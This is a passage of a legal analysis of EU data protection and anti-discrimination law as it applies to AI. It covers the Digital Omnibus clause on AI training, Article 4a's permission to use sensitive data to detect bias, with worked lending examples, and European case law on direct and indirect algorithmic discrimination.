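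The privacy organisation noyb makes the sharpest criticism in *AI* (2026), published two days after the agreement. It argues that the clause would make almost any use of personal data lawful if it took place in the context of AI, including data about people who have never been customers of an AI company, and chats and posts from decades ago. noyb expects large American companies, which already hold the most data, to benefit most. It also dismisses the safeguards in the text, because the duties they refer to would apply anyway.

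Cornelißen argues that the clause would keep the balancing test, because it refers to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interests. That is the more natural reading, and noyb overstates the clause's effect when it describes such processing as automatically lawful. For sensitive data, developers would also have to meet the conditions of the new exception.

noyb is on firmer ground about the right to object. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right, whereas the Council refers to the existing one in Article 21, under which people must give reasons relating to their own situation and a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. Neither version does much for someone whose data are already in a finished model. ztfr.eu notes that there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution after training.

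### How the member states voted

Reports conflict on how Germany voted. Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. A day later, noyb wrote that the Council had approved it with Germany's support. Cornelißen also says Germany voted against it, but cites Rudl's outlet, netzpolitik.org, so this is not independent confirmation.

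Rudl's version is more likely to be correct, because it names all three opponents and explains what Germany disliked. The German government wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the new cookie rules first, and wanted websites to wait three months, not four, before asking for consent again. Cornelißen adds that Germany considered the protection of trade secrets too weak. None of these complaints concerns AI training. Germany may therefore have supported Article 88bis and still voted against the package, which would explain noyb's account.

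The European Council, made up of the heads of state or government, had called for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026). That is no longer realistic, since Parliament does not expect to have settled its position by then. Its political groups still disagreed widely in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). By noyb's count, 248 of the amendments from the centre-right European People's Party would weaken privacy.

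## The European permission to use sensitive data against bias

A lender that does not know its applicants' ethnic origin cannot tell whether its model turns away more creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group than from another. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the lender from collecting that information unless an exception applies, even though one purpose of the rule is to prevent discrimination. In 1973, the Council of Europe was already advising against recording information that could lead to unfair discrimination.

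The auditors of a Dutch government agency ran into this problem, as van Bekkum (2024) recounts in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. The agency pays higher grants to students who live away from home, and it used software to find students who might be lying about their address. The software used the student's type of education, age and distance to the parents' home. To find out whether these factors act as proxies for ethnicity, the auditors needed to compare them with the students' ethnicity, but they had no such data. They instead tested for differences between groups that the law does not protect. Public statistics on ethnicity by postcode would probably not have helped, because they describe all residents and not just students with grants.

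### Whether the GDPR needed a new exception

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) argue in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht*, the Dutch version of a 2023 paper, that the GDPR is an obstacle to such tests, although some anti-discrimination lawyers had suggested otherwise. An employer could ask job applicants for consent, but applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse, so their consent is usually invalid. The employer could instead ask rejected applicants once it has filled the post, though too few might agree.

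Article 9 also has an exception for legal claims, but it covers only concrete disputes, so a company can't rely on it to test a model just to avoid being sued. The exceptions for employment law, public interest and research depend on further legislation. Before the AI Act, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius knew of no such law in the EU that allowed organisations to use sensitive data to test AI systems.

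A main argument for a new exception is that organisations need sensitive data to find out whether their AI models discriminate. A company that finds discrimination can try to correct the model, and stop using it if that fails. Regulators and researchers could also check models more easily if companies held the data.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius list several arguments against an exception. Storing sensitive data interferes with privacy even if nobody looks at it, as both the CJEU and the European Court of Human Rights have recognised. The data may leak. A company that has recorded its customers' sexual orientation for a bias test may later use it for marketing, or the police may demand it. Companies might also use bias testing as a pretext for collecting sensitive data. On this point, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite a 2021 report for EDRi and warn that too broad an exception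 could lead to large-scale data collection, particularly about vulnerable groups. Finally, methods for removing bias are immature, so people might give up some privacy without getting a fairer model.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius say in *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination* that they kept changing their minds while writing. One would decide overnight that the risks were too high and phone the other to say so. They concluded that whether to allow the use of sensitive data against bias is a political choice.

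The objection about immature methods is the weakest of these, because measuring a gap takes only simple arithmetic and a company can abandon a model it cannot fix. The risks of leaks and pretexts are more serious, but they depend heavily on who may hold the data, for how long and under whose supervision.

### The first answer, for high-risk systems only

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contained a narrow exception. Article 10(2) requires the provider of a high-risk system, the party that develops it, to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases and to take appropriate measures against them. Article 10(5) allowed the provider to use special category data for this purpose where strictly necessary. Recital 70 called this a matter of substantial public interest, which is one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR.

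High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or help judges decide cases. Dating apps are not among them. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the dating app Breeze had to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. As van Bekkum notes, Article 10(5) did not give Breeze permission to use the data it needed.

Article 10(5) also left out deployers, those who use a system. This was a serious omission, because discrimination often depends on where and how a model is used. A company may train a credit model on borrowers across Europe and find no gap between ethnic groups, while a bank that uses it in a single city gets very different results. Only the bank has those applicants' records, and Article 10(5) did not allow it to add their ethnicity to them.

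### How Article 4a replaced it

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Article 4a that would extend the permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The proposal would also loosen the test of strict necessity. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted on 20 January 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported the extension in principle, because no list of high-risk systems can include every system that might harm people. They objected to the looser test and asked for strict necessity throughout.

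The political agreement restored that standard, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm summary published by Mondaq. Negotiators reached the agreement on 6 May 2026 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). Parliament approved the text in June, and it entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Documents*). The table compares the three versions.

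| Who wants to use the data | Article 10(5), 2024 | Commission's proposal, 2025 | Article 4a, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | If strictly necessary | If necessary | If strictly necessary |
| Deployers of high-risk systems | Not covered | If necessary and proportionate | If strictly necessary |
| Providers and deployers of other AI systems and models | Not covered | If necessary and proportionate | If strictly necessary |

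The authorities had asked lawmakers to limit the permission for systems that are not high-risk to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm. Article 4a(2), as published in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, instead covers biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Almost any suspected ethnic bias in a lending or hiring tool would qualify. The authorities had also asked for examples, and recital 9 gives one: tools that score applications for public permits or licences.

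Article 4a(2) expressly creates no obligation to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must do so under Article 10(2). A dating app, or a bank that buys its credit model, may test for bias, but Article 4a(2) does not require it to.

The sentence also affects the choice of legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible basis for providers, because Article 10(2) of the AI Act requires them to examine their data. A deployer that tests voluntarily has no such obligation and would probably have to rely on legitimate interests.

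For now, many providers are in the same position, because the regulation also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, Parliament and the Council had both settled on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring. Recital 9 confirms that providers may already use Article 4a to prepare.

### Six conditions

Whoever relies on Article 4a must meet all six of its conditions. For the lender they mean the following:

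- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- (b) The lender technically limits re-use of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- (c) It strictly controls and documents access, and the people with access have a duty of confidentiality.
- (d) No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- (e) It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
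- (f) Its GDPR records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Condition (a) requires the lender to consider alternatives first. One alternative is to guess ethnicity from postcodes, but this can understate the gap between groups, and a more accurate guess would itself be sensitive data.

Synthetic data are invented records with the same statistical patterns as real ones. A developer usually needs a sample of real sensitive data to produce a realistic set, so van Bekkum expects some providers to need the permission just to create the synthetic data. Experts disagree about how useful such data are for testing.

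A provider's assessment may later prove wrong. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers show that a government agency could have corrected its recruitment system with census data, and so had collected sensitive data unnecessarily. If the lender faced a similar challenge, its written reasons under condition (f) would be its main defence.

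Condition (d) causes difficulties when one company develops a model and 20 banks use it. Each bank may now test the model on its own applicants, but it may not send their ethnicity to the developer, who is usually the one able to correct the model. The bank could report only totals, such as approval rates by group. It could also run the training itself and return only the new weights. Recital 69 of the AI Act, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), encourages such technology, which brings the algorithm to the data. This works only if nobody can extract personal data from those weights.

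Article 4a does not require anyone to disclose their ethnicity, so the lender's borrowers may still refuse. Van Bekkum adds that it is unsettled whether people should state their own ethnicity or an organisation should assign it by fixed criteria.

### How much data is strictly necessary

The CJEU considers a measure necessary only if no less intrusive one would be effective. Van Bekkum concludes from the word "strictly" that the lender must define precisely which bias it is looking for and use as little data as possible, for example a sample instead of all 50,000 records.

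Statistics gives a rough idea of the size of that sample. Suppose the lender wants to know whether its model wrongly refuses more good borrowers in one ethnic group than in another. It takes past borrowers who repaid and checks how many of them the model would have refused. The number it needs from each group is about

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates of wrongful refusal. The factor 7.85 gives the lender an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the rates are 10 and 20 percent, about 200 people from each group are enough. If they are 10 and 12 percent, the lender needs about 3,800 from each.

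The amount of data that is strictly necessary therefore depends on how small a gap the lender should be able to find, which Article 4a does not specify. A lender that tests only for large gaps protects its borrowers' privacy better but may miss real discrimination.

Small groups, including many groups of disabled people, bear more of the burden. If 500 of the borrowers who repaid are blind, the lender could reliably detect only gaps of about 4 points or more, even using data on all 500. A small sample of the ethnic majority would be enough. People with rare impairments are also easier to recognise in a data set after the lender has removed their names.

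### Measuring, reweighting and constraining

The AI Act does not define bias, and Van Bekkum reads the permission in Article 10(5) narrowly. Article 10(2) deals with training, validation and testing data sets, so on this reading the provider may use sensitive data to look for biases in those data sets, but not in the model itself or in how a deployer uses it. The same argument applies to the first paragraph of Article 4a, which still refers to Article 10(2).

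**Measuring error rates by group.** Comparing wrongful refusals between groups, as above, is the most obvious kind of bias detection. *It's complicated* (2025) gives calculating such fairness measures as an example of what Article 10(5) was for. But on the narrow reading, it is doubtful that the article permits even this, because an error rate describes what the model does with the data rather than the data itself.

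**Reweighting the training data by group.** Suppose the lender has 1,000 records. Of 800 borrowers in the majority, 700 repaid, and of 200 in the minority, 100 did. To stop the model from learning this difference, the lender can count some records more heavily than others, using the formula

weight = (share in the group × share with the outcome) ÷ share with both

A minority borrower who repaid gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 1.6, and one who defaulted gets 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 0.4. With these weights, the 200 minority borrowers count as 160 who repaid and 40 who defaulted. The majority's repayment rate also becomes 80 percent, so group membership no longer predicts repayment.

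This corrects the data set itself, so it fits even the narrow reading. But the lender must show that the difference was a bias of the kind the Act describes. This is easy to show if the minority was under-represented or loan officers had recorded its late payments more strictly. It is harder if the records are accurate, because the lender would be changing what the model learns about real defaults.

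**Fitting with a fairness constraint.** The lender leaves the records unchanged and adds a penalty for the gap between the groups' average scores, as in the formula for training-only use. This corrects the model rather than the data, so under the narrow reading the permission does not cover it.

| Use | Whose ethnicity the lender needs | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring error rates | A test sample | Doubtful | Covered |
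| Reweighting | Everyone whose record it reweights | Covered | Covered |
| Fairness constraint | A sample may be enough | Not covered | Covered |

A constraint can require sensitive data about fewer people than reweighting does, since the software can compute prediction errors from all 50,000 records and measure the gap between ethnic groups from the few thousand people whose ethnicity the lender knows. The narrow reading could therefore allow the more intrusive method and forbid the less intrusive one, which is hard to reconcile with strict necessity.

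The new second paragraph also weakens the narrow reading, because it refers to detecting and correcting biases without mentioning data sets. If the first paragraph covered only data sets, a dating app could use a fairness constraint but the provider of a high-risk hiring system could not, even though the hiring system is the one the Act requires its provider to examine. This makes the wide reading more convincing, and the first paragraph permits it because it refers to bias "in relation to high-risk AI systems". A lender that builds its own credit model is also its deployer, so it could try to rely on the second paragraph under either reading.

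Separate approval thresholds for each group are harder to justify, because the lender would need to know every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the model. Article 22(4) of the GDPR might not prevent this, because Article 4a could count as one of the public-interest laws that Article 22(4) accepts. But the lender would have to show that methods using only past borrowers' data do not work well enough.

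### A model that changes every month

Condition (e) seems to assume that a developer corrects a model only once. Suppose the lender refits its model every month with the latest repayments. In January it reduces the gap between ethnic groups to 1 point, but refitting the model in February may widen it again.

Read literally, the condition requires the lender to delete the ethnicity data in January, once it has corrected that month's model. It would then have to collect the same data again in February, and up to 12 times a year in total, which could expose borrowers to more risk than keeping the data in a single secure store. On the opposite reading, the lender never finishes correcting a model that keeps changing, so it may keep the data until the retention period ends. The lender sets that period itself, although the GDPR forbids keeping data longer than necessary.

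Another part of the AI Act supports some continued storage. *It's complicated* explains that Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to deal with feedback loops. The lender's model can create such a loop because the lender learns only whether the people it approved repaid, then trains the next version on those results. A provider can hardly control this bias over time if it has to delete the data after the first correction.

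The most workable reading is that the lender may keep the records it needs for the next planned correction, with a fixed end date, and must delete the rest. If several monthly checks find no significant gap, the lender will have difficulty arguing that it still needs the full set. The regulation does not settle the matter, nor does it specify whether a gap of 1 point counts as corrected.

Deletion also prevents the lender from repeating the test if a rejected applicant sues two years later. The lender should therefore keep the totals for each group, which are usually anonymous if the groups are large.

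### The British monitoring rule

The United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 2018 contains a broader permission. It allows an organisation to process data on ethnic origin, religion or belief, health or sexual orientation if this is necessary to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment between groups, in order to promote or maintain that equality. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius found similar exceptions in at least six other places outside the EU, including Ghana, Jersey and South Africa.

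Because the British rule is not limited to AI, a British school could use it to check decisions that people make without any software, as well as programs like the one at St George's, whose weights an employee had set by hand. Van Bekkum doubts that the AI Act's definition of an AI system covers such traditional rule-based software, so a European school might not be able to check it under Article 4a.

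Unlike Article 4a, the British rule lets individuals require an organisation, in writing, to stop using their data for monitoring.

British organisations also cannot use the permission for measures or decisions about a particular person in the data. Measuring error rates is clearly allowed. Refitting a model on past borrowers' data is probably allowed too, because the new weights are used to decide about other people. Setting separate thresholds for each ethnic group is not allowed, because the lender would use an applicant's ethnicity to decide on that applicant's loan.

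### A permission to process is no defence to discrimination

Article 4a lifts the prohibition in Article 9 of the GDPR, but it does not amend the EU's equality directives. Suppose the lender meets all six conditions and then sets a higher approval threshold for the ethnic majority. A majority applicant who is refused can still claim direct discrimination, and the lender's permission to process the data is not a defence. The lender would need a justification in anti-discrimination law, such as the limited room for positive action. The same applicant would have a weaker case if the lender had only measured error rates, because measuring them does not change anyone's score.

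A lender that finds a gap and does nothing also takes a risk, because its records would show that it knew of the disadvantage, and a court might ask why it kept using the model.

This gives deployers a reason not to test, because Article 4a(2) does not oblige them to. But as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out, they can be liable for indirect discrimination they did not know about. Since July 2026 it has also been much harder for them to argue that data protection law kept them from finding out.

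## Direct and indirect discrimination in European law

The EU equality directives all distinguish direct from indirect discrimination, and a company's chances of defending its model depend largely on which of the two a court finds. The most relevant directives here are the Racial Equality Directive, the Employment Equality Directive and a 2004 directive on sex discrimination in goods and services.

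### Two definitions and their defences

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse, because of a protected attribute, than another person in a similar position is, was or "would be" treated. A lender that deducts points from applicants for being women discriminates directly, whether it dislikes women or has found that women in its records defaulted more often.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. For example, a lender that refuses all part-time workers will turn away more women than men. Such a policy is still lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

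Direct discrimination has no such general defence. An employer may insist on an attribute that the job genuinely requires, as when a theatre casts a role, and a refuge may admit only women. Age is the main exception, because the Employment Equality Directive lets member states allow people to be treated differently because of their age if this is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim.

Kelly-Lyth (2023) explains in *Algorithmic discrimination at work* that using a model counts as a practice under the rules on indirect discrimination. If a rejected applicant shows that the model disadvantages her group, the company must name a legitimate aim, and saving money is unlikely to suffice. The model must also be a suitable means to that aim, and the company must have no option that discriminates less. Kelly-Lyth concludes that a company should switch if it can reasonably obtain an equally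 accurate but less biased model. Höltgen and Oliver showed that equally accurate models can treat groups very differently, so a lender that trained only one model may struggle to show that it could not have used a less biased one.

The legal scholar Philipp Hacker expects companies to pass this test easily, because a model that predicts well will usually outperform any human method. Kelly-Lyth replies that high accuracy may mean little. She imagines an employer whose model favours applicants who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports, because past employees with those traits got good reviews and were promoted quickly. If the managers who wrote the reviews preferred men, the model accurately predicts their preference. She suggests courts could ask employers to explain why such features matter for the job.

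The open-ended test makes it hard to know in advance whether a model is lawful. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2020) that an applicant may also be unable to start a case. Someone refused by a bank's website does not see the reason or the refusal rates of other groups.

### Sex in the insurer's model but not in the premium

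Insurance law comes closest to separating what a company may learn from how it may treat people. Under Article 5(1) of the 2004 directive, using sex as an actuarial factor must not result in "differences in individuals' premiums and benefits". Article 5(2) let member states permit proportionate differences where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk.

Belgium used this exemption for life insurance. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons recounts. In 2011 the CJEU declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012, even though it required accurate statistics. The court found that an exemption without a time limit conflicted with the directive's aim of equal treatment.

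The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) state that Article 5(1) "does not prohibit the use of gender as a risk-rating factor in general". Insurers may still collect, store and use data on sex at the aggregate level, as long as this does not lead to differences between individuals. The guidelines list internal pricing, calculating reserves and buying reinsurance as permitted uses.

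Suppose men cost a motor insurer €600 a year on average and women €400. If half of its customers are men, it needs €500 per customer to cover claims. If 60 percent are men, it needs €520. The insurer may use customers' sex to calculate these amounts, but it must charge men and women the same price if their other risk factors are the same.

The guidelines also allow insurers to use factors that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". An insurer may charge more for cars with powerful engines, even if more men drive them, but may not base motor premiums on the driver's height or weight.

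An insurer may need data on sex to apply this distinction. Suppose a large engine adds €100 to expected claims and being a man adds €200. Men make up 70 percent of drivers with large engines and 40 percent of those with small ones. A model fitted without data on sex would add 100 + 200 × (0.7 − 0.4) = €160 for a large engine. The extra €60 arises because engine size acts as a proxy for sex. If the insurer includes sex in training and then uses the same average value of it for every driver when setting prices, as Pope and Sydnor proposed, the surcharge falls to €100.

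The guidelines do not mention this method, but it fits their reasoning, because no premium then depends on the customer's sex and the engine no longer serves as a proxy for it. They would give less support to an insurer that used sex in training to find better proxies for men, because those proxies would bring back the differences that Article 5(1) forbids.

Health and life insurance are an exception to the separation. The guidelines let insurers consider sex when they assess factors such as a family history of breast cancer, which indicates a different risk for a woman than for a man. In effect, sex becomes an input at prediction time.

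The guidelines do not bind the CJEU, and they interpret a rule specific to insurance and related financial services. The Racial Equality Directive has no equivalent rule, so a lender that trains a model on data about ethnic origin can cite the guidelines only by analogy.

### The Finnish credit score

In July 2015 a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties from a sparsely populated rural area tried to buy building materials online on credit. The credit company Svea Ekonomi refused him and at first said it did not have to give a reason, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*.

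He had no payment defaults in the company's records or in the national credit file. Svea Ekonomi had not asked about his income. It relied on a score from an outside supplier, whose system awarded points for place of residence, sex, age and first language according to how common poor credit records were in each group. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The man would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

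Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice on 21 March 2018, a date given in the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination, meaning discrimination on several grounds at once. The tribunal set a conditional fine of €100,000, payable if the company continued the practice. Svea Ekonomi announced an appeal but never filed one, so the decision is final.

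The tribunal objected to judging a man by how often others like him default. Suppose 6 percent of men and 4 percent of women have poor credit records. A score based on sex would then rate every man as a 50 percent greater risk than any woman, although 94 percent of men have no such record. The tribunal also held that nobody could deduce the man's ability to repay from his rural address, even with statistical methods.

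AlgorithmWatch interprets the decision as saying that a lender may not refuse credit solely because of a score that uses nothing from the person's own credit history. Applied broadly, that principle would be a problem for every predictive model, since a score based on income also depends on how others with the same income behaved. The directives support a narrower principle, that people must not be judged by how others who share a protected attribute behaved. Finnish law protects more attributes than the directives do, including language.

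The system used the man's attributes as inputs, so the tribunal did not have to consider the use of such attributes only in training. The tribunal's objection would apply less clearly to a model that had learned from the sex of past borrowers but gave men and women with the same finances the same score.

### Job advertisements and users' clicks

A system that learns from users' behaviour can produce group differences of this kind without anyone programming them in. In 2022 and 2023 the campaign group Global Witness placed advertisements for real jobs on Facebook in several countries and let the platform decide who saw them. Men saw 90.9 percent of the advertisements for jobs that men typically hold, such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6 percent of those for jobs such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising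 model*.

Facebook's algorithm learns from clicks. Suppose it shows an advertisement for a mechanic to 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 30 of the men and 20 of the women click on it. Software that only maximises clicks and has no information about users except their sex would from then on show the advertisement only to men. The remaining women would never see it, although about 2 percent of them would be interested.

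On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated on the basis of gender. The Institute treated showing job advertisements as a service under Dutch equality law. Global Witness's tests established a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, reports that the Institute also imposed a duty of care on Meta to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and neutralise any it finds.

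That duty bears on training, because a company cannot satisfy it merely by showing that it never told the software to prefer men.

The French rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 and gave Meta three months to act. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither body's findings bind Meta as a court judgment would.

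It is odd that the French watchdog classified the practice as indirect discrimination. HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes the watchdog as finding that the system treats users differently "because of their gender", which is close to the definition of direct discrimination. In the Dutch case, Meta acknowledged that data on gender can be part of the algorithm. If gender was an input that determined who saw a job, the case for direct discrimination was strong, and Meta would have lost the chance to justify the practice.

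### When a proxy amounts to the attribute

Most lawyers treat discrimination by algorithms as indirect. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that this view is legally flawed and that some common forms of algorithmic bias can be direct discrimination. Kelly-Lyth distinguishes two types of direct discrimination, inherent and subjective.

In inherent discrimination, the criterion itself is discriminatory, even if it doesn't name a protected attribute. In a British case from 1990, a council let people of state pension age swim for free. Pension age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 61 had to pay and his wife of the same age did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination, although the council's rule never mentioned sex. The CJEU reasoned similarly the same year in *Dekker*, where an employer had refused to hire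 a pregnant woman. It held that this was direct sex discrimination because only women can be refused work for being pregnant.

*Dekker* also shows that the link need only hold in one direction. The court treated everyone who is pregnant as a woman, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time. A hiring model that learned to mark down graduates of a women's college would rely on a similar one-way link. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a framework for proxies inextricably linked to a protected attribute. A company whose model uses such a proxy generally has no opportunity to justify it.

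The subjective route concerns the reasons for a decision. The most important EU case is *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company usually installed meters about 1.7 metres up, but in one mainly Roma district it placed them 6 to 7 metres up, where residents could not easily read them. The company said this was to prevent tampering. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma herself, complained.

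The CJEU held that Nikolova could rely on the Racial Equality Directive because she suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbours. The practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or maintained it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. The CJEU left that finding to the Bulgarian court but pointed to supporting evidence, such as the company's view that Roma were mainly responsible for tampering and its failure to prove the damage.

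*CHEZ* helps an applicant who can show why a postcode affects the score. If loan officers once marked down a Roma district out of prejudice and a lender trains a model to copy their decisions, the penalty for that postcode exists for reasons relating to ethnic origin. The word "maintained" could also cover a lender that discovers this in a bias test and keeps the penalty. The case does not establish that a postcode is a perfect proxy for ethnicity, since the district was an imperfect one in Nikolova's own case.

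The table applies these cases to several criteria.

| Criterion | Link with the attribute | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | Only women | Direct |
| Degree from a women's college | Almost only women | Probably direct |
| Living in a mainly Roma district | Most residents, not all | Direct if ethnic origin was the reason, otherwise possibly indirect |
| Engine size | More men than women | Indirect at most, and justifiable |

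A later judgment, *Jyske Finans* (2017), limits the argument. A Danish finance company had asked a customer born in Bosnia and Herzegovina for extra identification before approving a car loan, because his driving licence showed that he was born outside the EU and the associated countries. The CJEU found neither direct nor indirect discrimination, holding that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin, which depends on several factors. By the same reasoning, most postcodes do not establish ethnic origin either.

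However, models can combine many weak clues to a protected attribute into a strong one. No European court has said how strong a learned link must be to count as inextricable, and a fixed percentage would be hard to derive from the cases because they concern links that follow from a rule or from biology.

A different objection draws on Campbell and Smith (2022), who argue in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* that discrimination is direct when a decision-maker treats someone adversely and regards the person's protected attribute as a factor in favour of doing so. Their theory is not about algorithms, but it implies that a lender would not discriminate directly if its software found a proxy that nobody at the company knew about. A lender that deliberately chose the proxy still would.

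This account explains why deliberate masking is direct discrimination, but it fits the case law less well. The British council did not regard being a man as a reason to charge for swimming, yet its good intentions were no defence. Under this account, a company could also protect itself by learning as little as possible about its model.

In *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argue that prominent cases of algorithmic discrimination through proxies are a third form of discrimination, which was not foreseen when the distinction between direct and indirect was drawn. They may be right philosophically, but the directives give courts no third category with its own defences.

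The argument in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* is strongest where a criterion can affect only one group, or where the training data reflect decisions people made because of a protected attribute. Applying it to ordinary correlations would go too far, because a lender could then lose the right to justify using even income if men earned more than women.

### Before anyone has a score

Suppose the lender has trained but not yet used a model that deducts points for being a woman. The definition of direct discrimination requires that someone "is treated" less favourably, and its words "would be" apply only to the person with whom the victim is compared. Training alone does not fit the definition because no applicant has received a score.

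The CJEU has found direct discrimination without an identifiable victim. In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian company that installed doors said publicly that he would not hire fitters of a certain ethnic origin because customers did not want them in their homes. The court held that the statement was itself discriminatory, because it was likely to deter people from applying. A model on a developer's computer does not deter anyone, but if the lender announced that its new model would favour men, *Feryn* could cover that announcement even before anyone applied for a loan.

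The definition of indirect discrimination is more flexible because it covers a practice that "would put" a group at a disadvantage. A lender arguably has such a practice once it adopts a model as its lending policy, even if it has not yet scored anyone, but a developer still comparing draft models does not.

The directives also treat an instruction to discriminate as discrimination. A bank could therefore break the law by ordering a developer to build a model that scores Roma applicants lower, even before the model exists. An instruction to predict defaults accurately would not normally count as an instruction to discriminate, even if the resulting model disadvantages Roma.

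Once the lender uses the model, training matters again because it helps explain the lender's treatment of applicants. Suppose the model used ethnicity only in training. Two applicants who differ only in ethnicity get the same score, so the usual comparison shows no direct discrimination. Under *CHEZ*, however, a court could also ask why the model gives a certain postcode the weight it does.

The answer depends on how the lender used the attribute. Averaging ethnicity out stops it from distorting the weight on the postcode. But a penalty for the gap between groups may have given one postcode a bonus because many members of a disadvantaged group live there, which is a reason relating to ethnic origin. A rejected applicant from another postcode could rely on *CHEZ* to challenge the bonus, whatever their own ethnicity, as Nikolova could. The lender would reply that its reason was to prevent discrimination.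 No court appears to have decided such a case.

### Provider or deployer

The equality directives forbid discrimination in access to jobs, goods and services, so claims are usually against whoever offers these to the applicant. The directives do not use the AI Act's distinction between providers and deployers. In the Finnish case, an outside company had calculated the score, but the tribunal imposed its order on the lender. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights advises employers that they are responsible if their recruitment software discriminates.

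This protects applicants, who may not know which company built the model, but it is harder on a deployer that cannot see the training data. The bank may be able to recover its losses from the developer under their contract, but it cannot defend itself against the applicant's claim by blaming the developer. Refusing to explain its decision is also risky. Kelly-Lyth notes that in a direct discrimination case, the CJEU allowed courts to take into account an employer's failure to explain why it hired someone else.

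Meta was liable in the Dutch case because it both built the algorithm and used it to provide a service to job seekers. The liability of employers who place such advertisements is less certain. According to the Institute, 96 percent of Dutch employers use social media or online recruitment platforms to publicise vacancies. An employer that selects an all-male audience is plainly responsible, but one that asks for a mixed audience and reaches mostly men has much less control over the result.

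The equality directives are hardest to apply to a developer that only sells a model to banks. It doesn't offer the applicant a loan, so the directives may not cover its relationship with her. A company that also calculates the scores is more directly involved in the lending decision, and under Article 22 of the GDPR its score can itself count as the decision. The CJEU has not extended that reasoning to the equality directives.

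### Correction and positive action

The directives allow member states to adopt or maintain positive action, meaning specific measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected attribute. A private lender must therefore check whether national law lets it take such measures on its own initiative.

The CJEU has interpreted the permission strictly in employment cases about sex discrimination. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar rule because the employer had to consider each man's individual circumstances, which could lead it to choose him instead. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better qualified candidate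 of the other sex, unless the difference in qualifications was too great.

Separate approval thresholds for each ethnic group closely resemble the rules in *Kalanke* and *Abrahamsson*. The thresholds apply automatically, and the lender can reject an applicant from one group while approving someone from another with a lower estimated chance of repaying. Human review might bring the lender's policy closer to the rule in *Marschall*, but only if the reviewer could change the result.

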